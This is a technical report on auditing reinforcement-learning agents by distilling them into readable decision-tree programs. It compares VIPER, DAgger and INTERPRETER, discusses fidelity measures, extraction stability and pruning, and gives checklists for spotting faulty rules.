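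The weighted tree is clearly better for landing the spacecraft, but an auditor could not learn from it that the agent brakes at 30 m. This habit may be harmless, or it may be a clue to something odd.

The problem gets worse if the reward is faulty, because the weights come from a Q-function trained on that same reward. Suppose a delivery robot's reward includes no penalty for driving through flower beds. Driving through a bed and driving round it then have almost the same Q-value, so the states where the robot chooses between them get almost no weight, and a small tree may not show that the robot flattens the flowers. It would help an auditor to fit one tree with the weights and one without, and to look closely at any behaviour that appears only in the unweighted tree.

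### Agents without a Q-function

Many agents never learn a Q-function. PPO, a widely used training method, produces a network that gives a probability for each action. For such agents, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability in place of the Q-value. If the network gives two actions probabilities of 98% and 2%, the weight is ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.9, compared with 0.4 for probabilities of 60% and 40%.

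This substitution comes from maximum entropy reinforcement learning, where the differences between an ideal agent's log-probabilities equal the differences between its Q-values. This isn't guaranteed for ordinary agents, so for them the weight measures only how strongly the agent prefers one action. An agent can have a strong preference even in a state where its choice has no effect on its total reward.

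*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) uses a different stand-in for VIPER's weight, the margin between the network's two highest-scoring actions. The two measures are equivalent when there are only two actions, but may differ when there are more. If a car can avoid a wall by steering left or right, and the network scores both equally, the margin is zero, but VIPER's own weight would be large because driving straight on would be disastrous. Results from the two versions are therefore not strictly comparable, even when both are called VIPER.

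### How large the trees get

The best evidence for the weighting in the VIPER paper comes from Atari Pong, where a perfect score is 21. The researchers fitted trees of many sizes with both methods and noted the smallest tree that reached each score:

| Score in Pong | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

These counts include the leaves, so a tree of 769 nodes contains 384 tests. Extracting it took 80 rounds of 10 games each. A solver can handle a tree of that size in seconds, but a person would find it hard to keep in mind.

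The size of the extracted tree depends heavily on the task. For cart-pole, the pole-balancing task, a tree with one test and two leaves earned a perfect score. For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored slightly less than the network (4,014 against 4,189). Vasic and colleagues found that making VIPER's trees deeper stopped helping at 8 levels on their version of cart-pole and at 30 on Pong. They also found a one-line policy for cart-pole that earned the maximum reward by comparing a weighted sum of the four sensor readings with a threshold. Allowing a better kind of test can thus shorten a program at least as much as choosing the data cleverly.

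### INTERPRETER

Kohler and colleagues designed INTERPRETER to produce programs that people can read. It keeps DAgger's loop but changes the tree's inputs and outputs.

Before the loop starts, INTERPRETER drops the constant features, then adds the difference between every remaining pair as an extra column so that plain CART can produce oblique tests. The order matters because 200 features have 19,900 pairwise differences. When the researchers didn't remove the constant features first in the games with the most features, the fitting ran out of memory.

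The loop runs for ten rounds, each adding 10,000 steps of play. INTERPRETER uses VIPER-style weights if the agent has a Q-function and a fixed set of actions, and plain DAgger otherwise. The user sets the maximum number of leaves, K, which limits the tree to 2K − 1 nodes. This controls program length more directly than a limit on depth, since a tree 16 levels deep can have up to 65,536 leaves.

INTERPRETER then selects the tree with the highest reward, writes each test as an if-else statement in Python, and merges branches that lead to the same result. The whole process takes a few minutes on one laptop processor, with most of that time spent running the game.

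Programs with only 16 nodes beat the original networks on simple control tasks and in the games Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders. Programs with 64 nodes succeeded in six of eight Atari games. INTERPRETER also matched the networks on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Swimmer.

INTERPRETER failed on Tennis and on Walker2d and Hopper, two robots that have to keep their balance, the first on two legs and the second on one. Tennis resembles Pong, but the player moves in two directions and changes sides. A pair of 32-node programs, one for each side of the net, did better than a single 64-node program. A failed extraction means only that the auditor has nothing trustworthy to read and needs a larger program, better features or a narrower question, so it is not evidence against the agent.

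Ringer and Tokic had less success on HalfCheetah. They started from INTERPRETER's method and allowed 1,024 leaves, but their tree reached little more than half the network's score. They describe using recordings of the network and an ordinary tree learner, but do not mention the feature differences or the repeated rounds of questions. If they omitted these steps, that might explain the gap. On Walker2d, their tree scored 1,815 and the network 3,917.

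Ringer and Tokic also tried shrinking trees after extraction. Their most successful method counts how often the program visits each node, cuts the least visited ones, runs the program again and undoes the cut if the score falls too far. On a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls, it reduced a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, while the average score fell from 237 to 206. Scores varied so much between episodes that the exact difference means little. This kind of pruning may remove strange rules that the program rarely uses, so it would be sensible for an auditor to read the removed branches as well.

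### Whether the weighting helps

Kohler and colleagues also tested VIPER's main claim and did not find the same advantage. On the standard Atari version of Pong, trees of equal size performed about equally well on average with and without the weights. Kohler and colleagues say VIPER's result came from a custom implementation of Pong, but the VIPER paper describes the game as Atari Pong with a short summary of the ball and paddle as input.

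They offer three possible reasons. First, the weights may be poor when the agent has no well-estimated Q-function, and their Atari agents were trained with PPO, which doesn't produce one. Second, their trees could test differences between features, such as "ball minus paddle", so one line covers most of the game and perhaps too few mistakes remain for the weights to matter. Third, they limited the number of leaves, whereas VIPER's experiments limited the depth. A depth limit lets CART keep splitting in unimportant parts of the tree, so the weights there may mainly have saved nodes that a leaf limit would save anyway.

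A year later, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, extracting about 40,000 small policies with behaviour cloning, DAgger and Q-DAgger. Behaviour cloning was clearly worse than DAgger on both simple control tasks and simulated robots. Q-DAgger did best on Atari. This time the Atari agents were trained with DQN, which does learn a Q-function, so the result supports the first of the three explanations.

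The Atari evidence is thin. Only about 400 of the 40,000 policies were for Atari games, behaviour cloning wasn't tested on them, and the other methods ran only five times each. Q-DAgger wasn't tested on robots because it needs a fixed set of actions to compare. The extracted policies almost always matched the networks on simple control tasks, but on average they fell short on robots and Atari. None reached the target score in Seaquest, which has 180 features.

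An auditor who can query the original agent therefore has good reason to use DAgger rather than plain copying. If the agent has a real Q-function, a weighted tree is worth trying alongside an unweighted one.

Some researchers doubt that imitation is the right aim. *SPOT* (2025) points out that the best small tree for a task may behave quite differently from the best network, so forcing the tree to copy the network can make the tree play worse. This is a good objection if the tree will replace the network, but it has little force in an audit, where the tree is useful only if it behaves like the network.

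The choice of method also depends on the aim when agents work in teams. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends VIPER to several agents in two ways. The first extracts a tree for each agent while the other agents remain networks. The second grows all the trees together and drops training examples that too few of the trees would predict correctly, which gave better teamwork. For auditing a single team member, the first, simpler method seems preferable, because the tree has to work with the teammates that the original agent has.

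### Exact translation

Imitation gives only an approximation of a network, but an exact translation into a decision tree is also possible. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows how to construct one. In a common type of network, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so each neuron amounts to a yes-or-no test. Once the results of all the tests are known, the remaining multiplications and additions combine into a single linear formula. The tree therefore has one level of tests for each neuron and a formula at every leaf. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) formally proves that such a translation exists for every network of this type that has no loops.

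Aytekin trained a tiny network with four inner neurons to compute the square of a number between −2.5 and 2.5. Four tests give 2⁴ = 16 leaves, but many of the paths contradict themselves, for example by requiring x to be below −1.16 and above 0.32. Removing these leaves five cases, which amount to this program:

```
if   x < -1.16: y = -3.67*x - 3.22
elif x <  0.11: y = -1.00*x - 0.12
elif x <  0.32: y =  2.37*x - 0.50
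elif x <= 1:    y =  0.55*x + 0.09
else:           y =  3.47*x - 2.83
```

This is very useful to an auditor because it shows the network's faults. The thresholds are not symmetric around zero, so the network has not learned that a number and its negative have the same square. For inputs between about −0.12 and 0.21, it gives negative answers, although a square cannot be negative. Because the program is the network in another notation, these faults certainly belong to the network, and no further test is needed to confirm them.

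The number of possible leaves doubles with every neuron, so a first layer of 64 neurons allows 2⁶⁴ branches, about 18 billion billion. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, avoid most of them by building only the branches that a given set of inputs reaches. Even so, they project that translating a network with 10,000 inner neurons would take between 31 and 630 gigabytes of memory. Every test in these trees is also a weighted sum that can involve all the inputs, so even a short tree is hard to read. Monke and colleagues acknowledge this and use the trees to calculate how important each feature is, which gives the auditor accurate importance scores but not a readable rule.

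## Measuring how well the program matches the agent

An extracted program is worth reading only if it makes the same choices as the original agent. Researchers check this in several ways, and a program can score very well on one measure and very badly on another.

### Three measures

Let A(s) be the action the original agent takes in state s, P(s) the program's action there, and S a list of states to test them on. *Agreement* is the share of those states in which the two actions are the same. This is the usual meaning of fidelity, and *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) gives the standard formula:

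F = (1/|S|) · Σ 1[P(s) = A(s)]

The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

The *return gap* compares results instead of choices. J is the average return over many runs:

G = J(agent) − J(program)

*Weighted disagreement* counts each difference at what it costs, using the agent's Q-function:

L = (1/|S|) · Σ [Q(s, A(s)) − Q(s, P(s))]

In the landing example above, the tree fitted without weights had 90% agreement but lost an average of 8 points per record, while the weighted tree had 60% agreement and lost an average of 0.8.

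If S consists of the states the program visits, L times the number of steps in a run equals the return gap, broken down by state. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* proves that this equality does not hold on the agent's states unless L uses the program's own Q-function.

Both G and L can miss differences that cancel out. Suppose the agent has a bad habit that lowers its return by 5 points per run. A program that lacks the habit but makes an unrelated 5-point mistake has a return gap of zero. An estimated Q-function may not expose the habit either, because many agents always take the action with the highest estimated Q-value, and by that estimate the bad habit is the best choice.

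*Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that a controller's performance does not show how closely it matches the network it approximates. An audit should use agreement as the main measure and the other two measures to help locate the differences that matter.

### Whose states to test on

The agreement score depends heavily on which states S contains. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (Bewley, 2020) lists three options: the states the agent visits, the states the program visits, and states that someone picks out as interesting.

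The Mario copy described earlier shows how much measured agreement can depend on which states are used. Suppose the copy matches the expert in 99% of the states along the expert's route. In its own run of 1,000 steps, it makes a mistake at step 100 and spends the remaining 900 stuck against an obstacle that the expert would have jumped. It agrees with the expert in only about 10% of the states from that run.

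Bewley reports on decision trees that copied car-driving policies. The largest trees matched the original policy on more than 99.9% of unseen test cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. The test cases came from the original policy's driving, so they included few of the situations a tree gets into after a mistake.

For an audit, the states the agent visits matter most, because they show what the agent actually does. The states the program visits are a useful supplement because many of them lie slightly off the agent's usual route, where a faulty sensor or a gust of wind might put the agent. A low score on these states means the program is a poor guide to how the agent would recover, but the program may still describe normal behaviour correctly.

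Neither list would reveal a shortcut like the one in the corridor, where "step right" and "step toward the coin" agree on every state until someone moves the coin. The auditor therefore needs a set of states chosen to be unusual, and should report the program's score on them separately, because an average over a mixed set depends mostly on how many states of each kind it contains.

In a very small environment, the auditor can test every state. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* does this for a puzzle with a key and a locked door, which has 16,944 reachable states. It also reports agreement weighted by how often the agent visits each state, because an unweighted average counts a state the agent never enters as much as one it enters in every run.

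When an agent acts partly at random, most studies count the program as agreeing if it picks the agent's most likely action, which is also the action DAgger records. If the agent takes that action 90% of the time, a program with 100% agreement will match only 90% of the agent's actual moves.

Kohler and colleagues compared 40,000 small policies and found that DAgger did better than plain copying, but they judged the policies by their return. Their results are good evidence that DAgger produces policies that perform better, but weaker evidence that those policies describe the agent better.

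### What 97.9% agreement means over an episode

A study of drone teams, *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, reports 97.9% agreement in episodes of up to 200 steps. This sounds nearly perfect, but the expected number of disagreements in a full episode is

200 × 0.021 = 4.2

If disagreements occur independently, the chance of an episode without any is 0.979²⁰⁰, or about 1.4%. So in nearly every episode, the tree mispredicts at least one of the drone's actions. Five drones, each with its own tree, would produce about 21 disagreements per team episode.

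The disagreements are unlikely to be independent, though, because they tend to cluster in particular situations. A program could also score 97.9% by matching the agent perfectly in nine episodes out of ten and disagreeing 42 times in the tenth. This would be a very different program for an auditor, because the tenth episode probably contains something the program does not represent at all. Reporting the share of episodes without disagreements, alongside the average, would distinguish the two cases.

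It is tempting to ask how much return a given rate of disagreement can cost. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* proves that the return gap is at most

2 · R_max · ε / (1 − γ)²

where R_max is the largest possible reward in one step, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the disagreement rate on the agent's states, with later states discounted. For γ = 0.99, this is 20,000 · R_max · ε. But no two policies can differ by more than 200 · R_max at that discount, so the bound rules out nothing until agreement exceeds 99%. The paper also derives a much tighter bound by counting what each disagreement actually costs. In the key-and-door puzzle, it was typically about 13,700 times tighter. The rate of disagreement alone, then, tells us very little about the return.

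### High agreement without any reward

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, the VIPER paper, shows how poorly a program's agreement with the agent can predict its return. Theorem 2.3 of the paper concerns a small artificial environment, for which this report fills in specific numbers.

An agent starts on square 0 of a corridor whose squares run from −99 on the left to 99 on the right, and has 300 steps. A side room below square −98 is worth 300 points, and square 99 is worth 299.5. There are no other rewards, and the episode ends when the agent collects either reward or walks off the left-hand end. The original agent behaves perfectly, walking left to square −98 and stepping down to collect 300 points.

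Now compare two very simple programs, "always go left" and "always go right":

| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the program's states | 99% | 1% |
| Agreement on the agent's states | 99% | 0% |
| Return | 0 | 299.5 |
| Weighted disagreement per step | 1 | 0.0017 |

"Always left" visits 100 squares and makes the agent's choice on all of them except square −98, where it walks past the side room. That one disagreement loses all 300 points. "Always right" disagrees with the agent on every square it visits except the last, but it loses nothing up to square 98, because the agent would still have time to turn round there and reach the side room. The step onto square 99 loses half a point.

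As the corridor gets longer, the agreement of "always left" approaches 100% and that of "always right" approaches 0%, while the gap between their returns stays the same. The theorem holds for a corridor of any length.

Someone who wants a good controller should choose "always right", and the weighted measure picks it. But that program is almost worthless to an auditor, because it predicts that the agent will walk in the opposite direction from the one it usually takes. "Always left" describes 98 of the agent's 99 choices correctly. It gets the most important choice wrong, but an auditor who looks at that single disagreement will find the side room.

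### Copying the agent's mistakes

Bewley traces this conflict to older research on extracting rules from neural networks. When the agent makes a mistake, the program can either copy it, which improves the match, or correct it, which improves the score. An auditor needs to see the mistake, so Bewley calls a program that generalises better than the agent "an actively bad result".

VIPER and INTERPRETER keep the tree with the highest reward, which favours trees that correct the agent's flaws over trees that copy them. For example, an agent might sometimes freeze near a wall and average 90 points. If eight of ten candidate trees copy the freezing and score 90, while the other two miss it and score 95, choosing by reward returns a tree without the flaw, although most of the candidates would have revealed it. Weighting states by reward can have the same effect earlier in the process, as with the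 robot that flattened flower beds. It is safer to choose the tree that agrees best with fresh recordings of the agent.

If a program outscores its agent by more than the usual variation between runs, it has failed to copy some of the agent's behaviour. This happened with the Lunar Lander tree described earlier and with the INTERPRETER programs that beat their networks at Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders. Kohler and colleagues reasonably present the INTERPRETER scores as a success, since they wanted programs that play well.

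*From Black Box to Executable Logic* shows one way this happens. Its method extracts a rule list, then edits the rules and keeps every edit that raises the return. With networks whose training had stopped early, the edited program beat the original in all 15 repetitions. According to the paper, an edit can change the program's behaviour in states the network rarely visits, where the network's own choices may be poor, so these edits remove the sort of behaviour an auditor is looking for.

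If the original agent acts partly at random and the program copies only the agent's most likely action, the program may score higher than the agent just because it has no randomness, rather than because it has lost a flaw. To check this, the auditor can switch off the agent's randomness and compare the scores again.

Bewley argues that someone interpreting an agent should never run the program as a policy. This seems too strict. Running it takes little compute, and a return higher or lower than the agent's is a useful warning that something is missing. But it is a mistake to treat a small gap between the two returns as proof of a good match, or to choose the program by its score.

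### Measuring agreement in practice

The auditor should hold out some complete episodes when fitting the tree and measure its agreement with the agent on those. Consecutive moments in a game are nearly identical, so if the test set is a random sample of moments, almost every test state will closely match one in the training data. The tree can then score well by memorizing particular episodes. The test episodes should also cover different starting conditions.

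Next, the auditor should break the score down by action. Suppose a driving agent coasts in 9,500 of 10,000 test steps and brakes in the other 500. A program that always coasts would score 95%. A program that matches 9,450 of the coasting steps and 340 of the braking steps would score 97.9%, yet it would miss about a third of the braking steps.

Such one-sided behaviour occurs in *ReShap* (2026), where one agent's recordings for each of two Atari games, MsPacman and RoadRunner, contain only one action. A program with a single leaf would match these recordings perfectly. An agreement score therefore needs a baseline, such as the score of a program that always picks the agent's most common action.

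A more demanding baseline is a simple model trained directly on the task, without the network. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) made this comparison for networks that predict numbers. Simple imitations often matched their network closely but lost its accuracy advantage over simpler models. In several cases they predicted the real outcomes less accurately than a linear model fitted to the original data. A network's distinctive behaviour may therefore lie in the few percent of cases that the imitation gets wrong.

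An audit should also break down agreement by region of the state space, such as "near a wall", "ball approaching" or "oxygen low". It is better to report the disagreement rate within each region than the region's share of all disagreements, because the share depends on how common the region is. In the drone study, 68% of the disagreements occurred in crowded areas and only 7% close to another drone. If such close encounters make up 1% of all steps, then with an overall disagreement rate of 2.1%, the rate within them is 0.07 × 2.1% / 1%, or about 15%.

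Finally, the auditor should look at the disagreements themselves. Recording the network's probabilities for each one helps, because a disagreement where the network was split 51 to 49 is much less interesting than one where it was 98% sure. If there are too many to inspect one by one, the auditor can label every test state "same" or "different" and fit a small tree to those labels. A result such as "different when the diver is on the left and the tank is low" points to behaviour that the program has missed, and often to a feature that should have been on the list.

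### Extracting more than once

Even perfect agreement does not show that the program follows the same rule as the agent. Kohler and colleagues extracted a program from a human expert's method for fertilising maize, and it reproduced every action. The expert followed a calendar, applying 27 units of fertiliser 39 days after planting, 35 units at 45 days and 54 units at 80 days. The extracted program makes five tests, each of which subtracts another quantity from a nitrogen reading. Only two of the tests use the number of days, while the others use grain weight, biomass and growth stage, which change over time as the plants grow. An agronomist found these features sensible, but someone reading the program would not guess that the expert was counting days.

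One way to find such arbitrary choices is to repeat the extraction with fresh recordings of the same agent and see which rules recur. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, trained one model on each of two medical datasets and extracted a small decision tree from each model 100 times, using a new random sample of 1,000 cases each time. They counted two trees as the same if they tested the same features in the same positions, even if the thresholds differed. The most common tree appeared in 44% of the extractions on mammography data, but in only 11% on another breast cancer dataset.

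Larger samples solved most of the problem. The researchers estimated how likely a new sample was to favour a different tree, and kept adding cases until that chance was below 5% or they reached 100,000 cases. The most common tree then appeared in 100% of extractions on the mammography data and 94% on the other set. For two competing trees, the required sample size is roughly

n = 5.4 · σ² / d²

where d is the average difference between their errors and σ is the standard deviation of that difference from case to case. Suppose exactly one of the two trees is right in 9% of states, so that σ² is about 0.09, and one tree has 1 percentage point more agreement than the other. Then about 4,900 states are enough to pick the same tree reliably. If the difference is only 0.1 points, it takes about 490,000.

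Extracted trees can have this instability even when their agreement score is high. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, extracted trees from a model of simulated data, with the limit on samples per test set between 10,000 and a million. Agreement averaged about 95% and hardly improved with more samples, but all 100 repetitions produced the same tree only when the limit was a million. They point out that instability matters most when the tree is supposed to explain the original model, not replace it.

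Extractions from agents may vary even more, because with DAgger each tree determines which states the next tree learns from. Language models add further variation. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), a language model tried to work out rules that researchers had planted in other models. It correctly identified a rule with a single test every time. When the rule had three levels of tests, it proposed a different structure on almost every attempt, with accuracies from 47% to 87%.

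It therefore makes sense to extract perhaps 20 programs from the same network and count how many contain each suspicious rule. Running one program for 100 episodes gives a more precise estimate of that program's score, but no information about what another extraction would produce. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) treats overlap between rules and agreement in behaviour as separate properties, and an auditor should report both.

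Requiring whole trees to match exactly is too strict. In the mammography example, the two most common trees differed only in the age group used in one test. It is more informative to count individual rules, or the features near the top of the tree, where each test affects the most states.

A rule that appears in 19 of 20 programs is unlikely to be an accident of sampling, but it may still be wrong about the agent. If two cues almost always move together, the fitting procedure will select the same one every time given a large enough sample, perhaps because it matches slightly better or allows a shorter tree. When some programs use one cue and some use the other, the auditor at least has a warning that the recordings cannot separate them. The breast cancer trees probably varied so much because they could split on a tumour's radius, perimeter or area, which carry nearly the same information.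 If 11 of 20 Pong programs used the ball and the other 9 used the opponent's paddle, the auditor would have good reason to run the agent with that paddle held still.

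## Reading the program for rules that should not be there

Once several extracted programs match the original agent well and share most of their rules, the auditor can read them and list suspicious rules to test on the agent.

### A checklist

It is easy to nod along to a program that plays well, so it helps to work through it in a fixed order:

1. List the variables the program uses, and the available ones it doesn't use.
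2. List the actions it returns, and count how often each appears.
3. For each test, ask why the task would need it.
4. For each comparison, check that it points the right way.
5. Convert each threshold into real units and look for something in the task that it corresponds to.
6. Look for branches that no state can reach, and for tests that lead to the same action either way.
7. Note how many recorded states reached each leaf.

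The two lists take a few minutes and can already give the auditor something to investigate. The Seaquest program that Kohler and colleagues print contains no test on oxygen. Before concluding that the agent ignores oxygen, the auditor should check that it was on the feature list and was not trimmed out. Excluding a rule that the researchers added by hand, 11 of the program's 13 outcomes fire a missile, which is a reason to check what the agent is rewarded for.

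To check the direction of a comparison, a reader has to know which action each side leads to. *ReShap* prints two formulas for cart-pole, one from its own method and one from an older method called SILVER. For the DQN agent, all four weights are positive in one formula and negative in the other, yet the two methods perform about equally well. A positive total probably means "push right" in one and "push left" in the other. A reader who assumed the same convention for both would wrongly report a serious fault.

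The reader also has to know what a high value of each variable means. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, print a short factory-scheduling program found by direct search, not by imitating a network. It computes a weighted sum of five quantities to decide whether to favour jobs with the most work left, and a second sum to decide whether to favour jobs with the fewest operations left. The share of machines that are free has a weight of −0.84 in the first sum and +1.66 in the second. So as machines become free, the program shifts from long jobs towards nearly finished ones, and a factory manager could judge whether that is sensible. But a reader can't interpret the weight of another variable, "machine load balance", without knowing whether a high value means an even load or an uneven one.

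Thresholds often need converting to meaningful units too. INTERPRETER's Pong program tests whether `Ball.x <= -0.61`, but the coordinates are rescaled, so a reader has to convert them to pixels before judging the threshold. A threshold is reassuring if it matches a wall or a braking distance. If it matches nothing, it may be left over from a particular training level, or it may only reflect a lack of recorded data around that value. In the landing example above, the 5.5-metre threshold was the midpoint between two recorded heights.

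An unedited CART tree has no unreachable branches, because CART only splits where recorded states fall on both sides. If a program contains one, somebody probably introduced it while converting or editing the program. Kohler and colleagues print a Pong fragment before and after simplification. The original moves the paddle up in one case and leaves it still in the others. The simplified version returns "UP" on both sides of its test, which is presumably a misprint, but anyone who read only that version would conclude that the paddle always moves up.

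The fitting itself can also produce the same pattern. Suppose the agent coasts in 99% of the records on one side of a test, but coasts in 60% and brakes in 40% on the other. CART keeps the test because it separates the records better, but both leaves are labelled "coast". Only the leaf counts show that the agent often brakes on the second side.

### A seven-line example

This invented program imitates a warehouse robot. The battery level is a percentage, the load is in kilograms, and `person` is the distance in metres to the nearest person. The feature list also included the time of day.

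```
if battery < 15:      return "CHARGE"
if load > 40:
    if person > 3:    return "SLOW"
    return "FAST"
if aisle == 7:        return "SLOW"
if person < 3:        return "SLOW"
return "FAST"
```

The program never uses the time of day, which seems fine for this task. The battery rule is sensible as long as 15% is enough to reach the charger from anywhere in the building. A heavy load plausibly calls for different driving.

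The comparison inside the heavy-load rule is backwards, though. With more than 40 kilograms on board, the robot drives slowly when everyone is far away and fast when someone is within 3 metres. A quick reader could easily miss this because they expect the robot to slow down for people. Putting all the tests on `person` side by side reveals the error, because with a light load the robot does slow down near people.

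The other fault is the rule about aisle 7. Nothing in the task explains why a robot should slow down there when nobody is near. Perhaps people often worked in that aisle during training, so the policy learned to treat the aisle number as a sign of people. An auditor can also catch a Pong agent that watches its opponent's paddle by asking why the task would need each test in the program. But the aisle 7 rule is correct if the warehouse has a speed limit there, so the auditor has to ask someone who knows the site.

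The leaf counts help the auditor decide what to test first. If 3,000 recorded states reached the heavy-load "FAST" leaf, the agent very probably drives fast near people, but if only four did, the leaf may be an accident of the recordings. Either way, the auditor can put a person 1 metre from a loaded robot in the simulator, and then swap the aisle numbers.

### Trees with a single leaf

*ReShap* extracted trees from agents that play MsPacman and RoadRunner. For the agents trained with A2C, which, like PPO, produces a probability for each action, both trees consist of a single leaf. The MsPacman tree always returns action 8 ("down-left" in the usual numbering), which matches the agent's action in all 173,506 recorded states. The RoadRunner tree always returns action 4 ("left"), which matches the agent's action in all 278,159.

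A tree like this could mean that the agent always takes the same action or that the extraction failed. In this case the recordings contain only one action, so the tree copied them correctly. In a separate calculation, every input had a negligible effect on the agent's choice. PPO agents recorded in the same way produced trees with several branches, so the software can evidently record more than one action.

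*ReShap* treats these two agents as uninformative. That is right for comparing extraction methods, since any method can copy a constant action. For an auditor, though, an agent that always holds the joystick in one direction would be the most important finding in the paper. Return alone might not reveal this behaviour in RoadRunner, because the bird is supposed to run left and can score some points that way.

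A third possibility is that these recordings show only the agent's most likely action in each state. The paper describes them as deterministic, which normally means this. If "left" has a probability of 30% in every state and each of the other 17 actions has less, the recordings will show only "left", although the agent would move in all directions if it chose at random according to these probabilities, as it did in training.

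*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, adds to the doubt. Its tree for an A2C agent in RoadRunner has at least four levels of tests, and the tree's labels came from the agent, so that agent took different actions in different states. The researchers may have trained that agent separately or recorded it differently. They also fitted the tree to only 153 states, one for each pair of the game's 18 actions, chosen because they seemed to lie on the border between the two actions. A tree fitted to such states can look varied even if the agent nearly always takes the same action.

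To find out which explanation is right, the auditor should first count the different actions in the raw recordings. If there are several and the tree returns only one, the extraction has lost the others, and a larger tree or a better feature list may recover them. If there is only one, the auditor should then check the network's probabilities. A top action at 30% suggests that the single action comes from the recording method, while one near 100% suggests that it comes from the agent.

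Two more checks can rule out less obvious causes. If the agent's return in the recordings is far below its return at the end of training, the recording software may be giving it images in the wrong format. The auditor can also query the network on states that a different agent visited. If the output is still the same in every state, the network does not use its input. If the output varies, the original recordings covered too few situations, as they did in the corridor where the coin never moved.

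### How much a person can follow

*Simulatability* means that a person can work through a model by hand. Kohler and colleagues take the idea from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who distinguishes between computing the next action from a given state and reading the whole policy. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves makes the first easy and the second hard, because computing an action takes 10 tests but the whole tree contains 1,023.

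The first sense is enough to investigate one incident, because the auditor only has to follow the path that led to it. An auditor looking for unknown faults needs the second sense, because the faults could be in any branch.

User studies are expensive, so Kohler and colleagues relied on computer measurements in their 2025 comparison of about 40,000 small policies. They used the time a policy takes to choose one action to approximate the effort of computing it by hand, and the policy's size in bytes to approximate the effort of reading it all. The policies were linear formulas, single-feature trees, oblique trees and small neural networks. The researchers first rewrote each policy as plain Python that carries out one operation after another. Without this step, policies of the same type got nearly the same values whatever their size, because the measurements mostly reflected the software library.

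Trees were easier to follow than neural networks when measured by time per action, but some networks did better than trees with a similar number of parameters when measured by size. No type of policy gave the best balance of readability and return in every environment. A small network did best on LunarLander, and a tree did best on Pong. When the researchers predicted the two readability measures from properties of the environment, the number of state variables mattered most, with 81% of the total importance for time and 36% for size. This suggests that shortening the feature list improves readability more than switching to another type of program.

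The main limitation is that nobody read the policies. Kohler and colleagues support their measures by showing that they agree with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier than equations and model size mattered. This is reasonable evidence for comparing types of program, but neither measure depends on whether the variables mean anything. Renaming `person` to `F7` in the warehouse program would leave its running time unchanged and shrink the file, so the program would score as slightly more readable, even though a reader could no longer spot the reversed comparison. The size measure is also awkward for programs with loops, because their written-out length can change from step to step.

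A very small program can still hide its behaviour. To illustrate the rewriting, Kohler and colleagues print a policy for MountainCar, in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. It computes three scores from the position p and the velocity v and takes the action with the highest:

```
left  =  0.969*p - 30.830*v + 0.575
coast = -0.205*p + 22.592*v - 0.63
right = -0.763*p +  8.237*v + 0.054
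```

Few readers would notice that the car stops accelerating when it is climbing fast. They would have to subtract the third line from the second to find that the program chooses coasting over pushing right when 0.558p + 14.355v is above 0.684. At position 0, halfway up the right-hand slope, that means any velocity above 0.048, about two-thirds of the maximum. This behaviour is harmless because the car is already fast enough to roll to the top, but harmful behaviour could be just as hard to spot.

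### Shortening the program

Pruning can make a large tree readable, but it can also remove the part an auditor needs. Besides the method based on visit counts described earlier, Ringer and Tokic tested two simpler ones. One cuts the tree at a chosen depth. The other turns a node into a leaf once the records that reach it are nearly all of one action. It measures this by impurity, where p_k is the share of records with action k:

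impurity = 1 − Σ p_k²

Suppose a driving agent coasts in 97% of the records at a node and accelerates towards a pedestrian in the other 3%. The impurity is 1 − (0.97² + 0.03²) = 0.058. With a limit of 0.06, pruning replaces everything below that node with "coast", so the program no longer shows that the agent sometimes accelerates towards a pedestrian.

After every cut, Ringer and Tokic also merge neighbouring leaves that return the same action. Merging never changes what the program does, so it is the safest way to shorten a tree, as long as the auditor has checked the leaf counts first.

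The visit-count method limits the return lost at each step and sets a floor on how far the return can fall overall. With a tolerance of 5% per step and a floor of 80%, a tree that starts at 100 points may drop to 95, then 90, 85 and 80, with every cut passing the check. In an audit, the check should measure agreement with the original agent instead of return, because a cut that removes a fault can leave the return unchanged or even raise it.

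Ringer and Tokic record every accepted cut and its measured effect, so the removed branches are easy to find. They measure readability by the number of leaves, but acknowledge that people may find a larger tree with clear variables easier to read than a smaller one.

With any method, the auditor should measure agreement on the same tree that people will read. *ReShap* cuts its printed trees to three levels for legibility but reports agreement scores and returns for the full trees, so readers don't know how well the printed trees match the agent.

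### What studies of human readers measured

The 19 practitioners in the INTERPRETER study rated explainability, interpretability, trust and how easily they could correct the program, each from 0 to 10. To rate trust, they had to say whether they could check that a policy "selects the correct action for the correct reasons", which is close to what an auditor needs to know. But they did not have to read the programs carefully, so the ratings show only that practitioners like the look of short Python trees. Kohler and colleagues also approached the participants themselves and asked for their names, which may have raised the ratings.

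Two other studies gave people a decision tree for MsPacman and the feature values for four states, and asked which action the tree would choose in each. The SILVER paper tested 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, and *ReShap* tested 50 people. The researchers in both studies recorded participants' accuracy, response times and trust in the tree.

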